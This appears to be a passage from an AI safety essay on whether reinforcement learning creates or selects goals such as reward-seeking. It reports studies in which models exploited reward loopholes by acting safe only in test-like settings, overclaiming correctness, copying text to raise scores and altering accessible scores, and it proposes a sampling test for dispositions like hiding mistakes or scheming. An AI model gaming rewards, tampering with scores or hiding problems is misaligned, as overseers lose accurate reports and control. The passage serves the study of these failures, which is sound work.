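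*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) examines more directly what models learn to pursue. It trained models in four environments, each with a loophole they could exploit for reward. The models often found the loophole without being told to look for it. They learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, to claim too readily that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score they could access. Their measured performance on the actual task sometimes stayed the same or improved, so ordinary monitoring could miss the change.

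The most relevant finding for goals is that the exploitation strategies transferred to other environments in "structured but limited ways". That is more transfer than one would expect if a model had learned only one trick for one environment, but less than if it had acquired a general goal of maximizing its score, which would lead it to look for loopholes almost everywhere. Other models also picked up the strategies when fine-tuned on a capable teacher's outputs.

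In several cases, the exploitation persisted longer when a model had learned it through reinforcement learning than when it had copied it. This is some evidence against treating reinforcement learning as the shallower kind of training, since a change can be hard to undo even when most parameters stay the same.

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses what a more general goal might look like. A reward-seeking model has the goal of getting a high reward on its current task. Redwood Research considers several related motives at least as plausible, and says that early signs of something like reward-seeking are appearing. A contributor to the online discussion *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* goes further and guesses that motives centred on reward now overpower character training in all current models.

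Even reward-seeking could come from pretraining, since human text describes many students who study only for the exam and employees who work only to meet a target. If a model seeks reward after reinforcement learning, that alone does not show whether the training created the motive or selected one already present.

### A large-k test for dispositions

Researchers could use a version of the pass@k experiment to investigate where a disposition came from. They would choose a disposition, such as hiding mistakes, and write several hundred varied situations in which it could appear. They would sample the pretrained model, the model from just before reinforcement learning and the final model many times in each situation. If the disposition never appeared in thousands of attempts by the model from just before reinforcement learning but was common in the final model, that would be good evidence that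 reinforcement learning created it.

A single appearance of a goal would be much weaker evidence than a single correct proof. Pretrained models can continue almost any kind of text, so with enough attempts they will play almost any character. Over hundreds of attempts, even a fairly accurate judge would also probably flag a harmless answer at least once. Cover@τ would measure dispositions better than pass@k, because it counts only behaviour that a model shows at some minimum rate.

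The results would depend heavily on the choice of prompts, because a pretrained model has no fixed character and is more likely to scheme when a prompt resembles a story about a scheming machine. The researchers would need to give every model the same range of prompts and report how much the rate of scheming varied across prompts.

To tell a goal from a collection of habits, researchers would also have to look at several decisions within each attempt. Suppose a model hides a problem in 10% of decisions, and each attempt involves five. If the decisions were independent, the model would hide a problem in all five in only one attempt out of 100,000. If it did so in 5% of attempts, the decisions would have to be linked. Training probably selected an existing pattern if the link was there before reinforcement learning, and may have created one if the link appeared only afterwards. The test should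 also include situations where hiding the problem earns nothing, since a model that hides problems only for reward does not have hiding them as its goal.

Existing experiments contain parts of this design. The coin-flip test compares a finished model with its pretrained version across many situations, but cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The experiments by Khursheed and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues do isolate it, but they start from models that had already had other post-training. They also measure ordinary rates of misbehaviour instead of searching for rare cases in a pretrained model. Researchers could combine the two approaches by training an open pretrained model in an environment with a known loophole. The code for the four environments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* is public.
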